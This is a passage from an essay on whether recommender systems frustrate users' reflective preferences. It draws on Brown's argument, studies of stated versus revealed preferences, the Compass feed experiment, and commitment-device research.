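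Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that doesn't reveal those desires. Watch time, such as Ruth's forty seconds on the noodle video, doesn't show whether a user watched because she liked the video, because she hated it, or because it caught her eye even though she thought it a waste of time.

Nina's current behaviour is the only evidence that the gossip suits her, since both her earlier preferences and her reflective ones count against it. Hers is therefore a stronger case for harm than Martin's. But her identity cascade is incomplete, because she doesn't see herself as someone who loves gossip. If the feed eventually changed her self-image too, she might come to approve of her evenings. Her desires would then agree, and she would pass Brown's first test of authenticity. A test based on second-order desires is therefore better at detecting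 a partial cascade than a complete one.

### How often people disown what they watch

Some evidence comes from *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the study with the mock feed and the ten coins. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged about equally with high- and low-quality ones. One participant said that liking one conspiracy post had once brought a great many similar posts.

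Judging from the recruitment figures, 34 of the 38 people who reached the comparison showed a gap. This isn't a good estimate of how often people disown what they click, because the researchers weren't trying to measure how common gaps are and excluded people without one from the interviews. A gap may also be easy to produce. A participant who spread ten coins almost evenly over eight posts would give most of them one coin each. If the researchers applied their limit of one coin to each type of post separately, she could show a gap by engaging with a low-quality post that she didn't mind.

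In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied fifteen people's actual YouTube Shorts feeds over ten days. A browser extension adjusted each feed to the person's preferences. Some participants received regular prompts to reflect on what they wanted to see, while the others had to set their preferences and start the adjustments themselves.

| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
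| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

For people without prompts, the videos they wanted to see made up almost exactly the same share of their watch time as of their feed. So on average, their watch time indicated very little about what they wanted, as we would expect from Brown's argument. But the groups were tiny, and people may have been indifferent to many of the other videos rather than wishing they hadn't seen them. The extension also suggested preferences to users, so it may have helped form the preferences it was meant to discover.

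### Whether stated preferences deserve more weight

The best defense of relying on engagement is that what people say they want can be aspirational. Nina may say she wants to read novels because she admires people who do, and a feed full of literary criticism might bore her. If she got that wish from a teacher who happened to love novels, it is as accidental as her taste for gossip, and the argument from arbitrary origins counts equally against both. Critics of second-order accounts of autonomy, including Gary Watson and Marilyn Friedman, question whether a desire deserves more authority just because it is about another desire.

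The researchers who ran the news study accept that "true" preferences may be impossible to establish, but they still think answers people have had time to consider reflect those preferences better than clicks do. That seems reasonable when people click in haste, though time to think also lets them work out which answer sounds best.

Choices that require giving something up can help separate a serious wish from an aspiration. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Keeping the limits is evidence that these people seriously wanted to use their phones less, although the experiment doesn't show which content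 they regretted.

Nina could try something similar by blocking gossip videos. Keeping the block for months would be strong evidence that she wanted to give them up. If she removed it after two days, she might have poor self-control, or she might never have wanted to give up gossip very much.

Behaviour can also reveal something a person hasn't yet put into words. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. A system that used only her stated preferences might never have recommended them. Brown concludes that recommenders can help people understand themselves if people use the recommendations to ask questions rather than accepting them as answers.

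People may misread why they see certain recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives, although the system was mainly responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "similar users", so people like Farah can tell whether a recommendation reflects their behaviour or where they live.

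He also wants users to have more control, but acknowledges that this could get in the way of self-discovery, since House probably wouldn't have asked for a sapphic playlist. Martin wouldn't ask for opera either. Brown proposes that the system describe the pattern it has noticed and ask whether the user wants more of it. That would let Nina say no to gossip, but it would help Martin only if the system had some reason to suggest opera.
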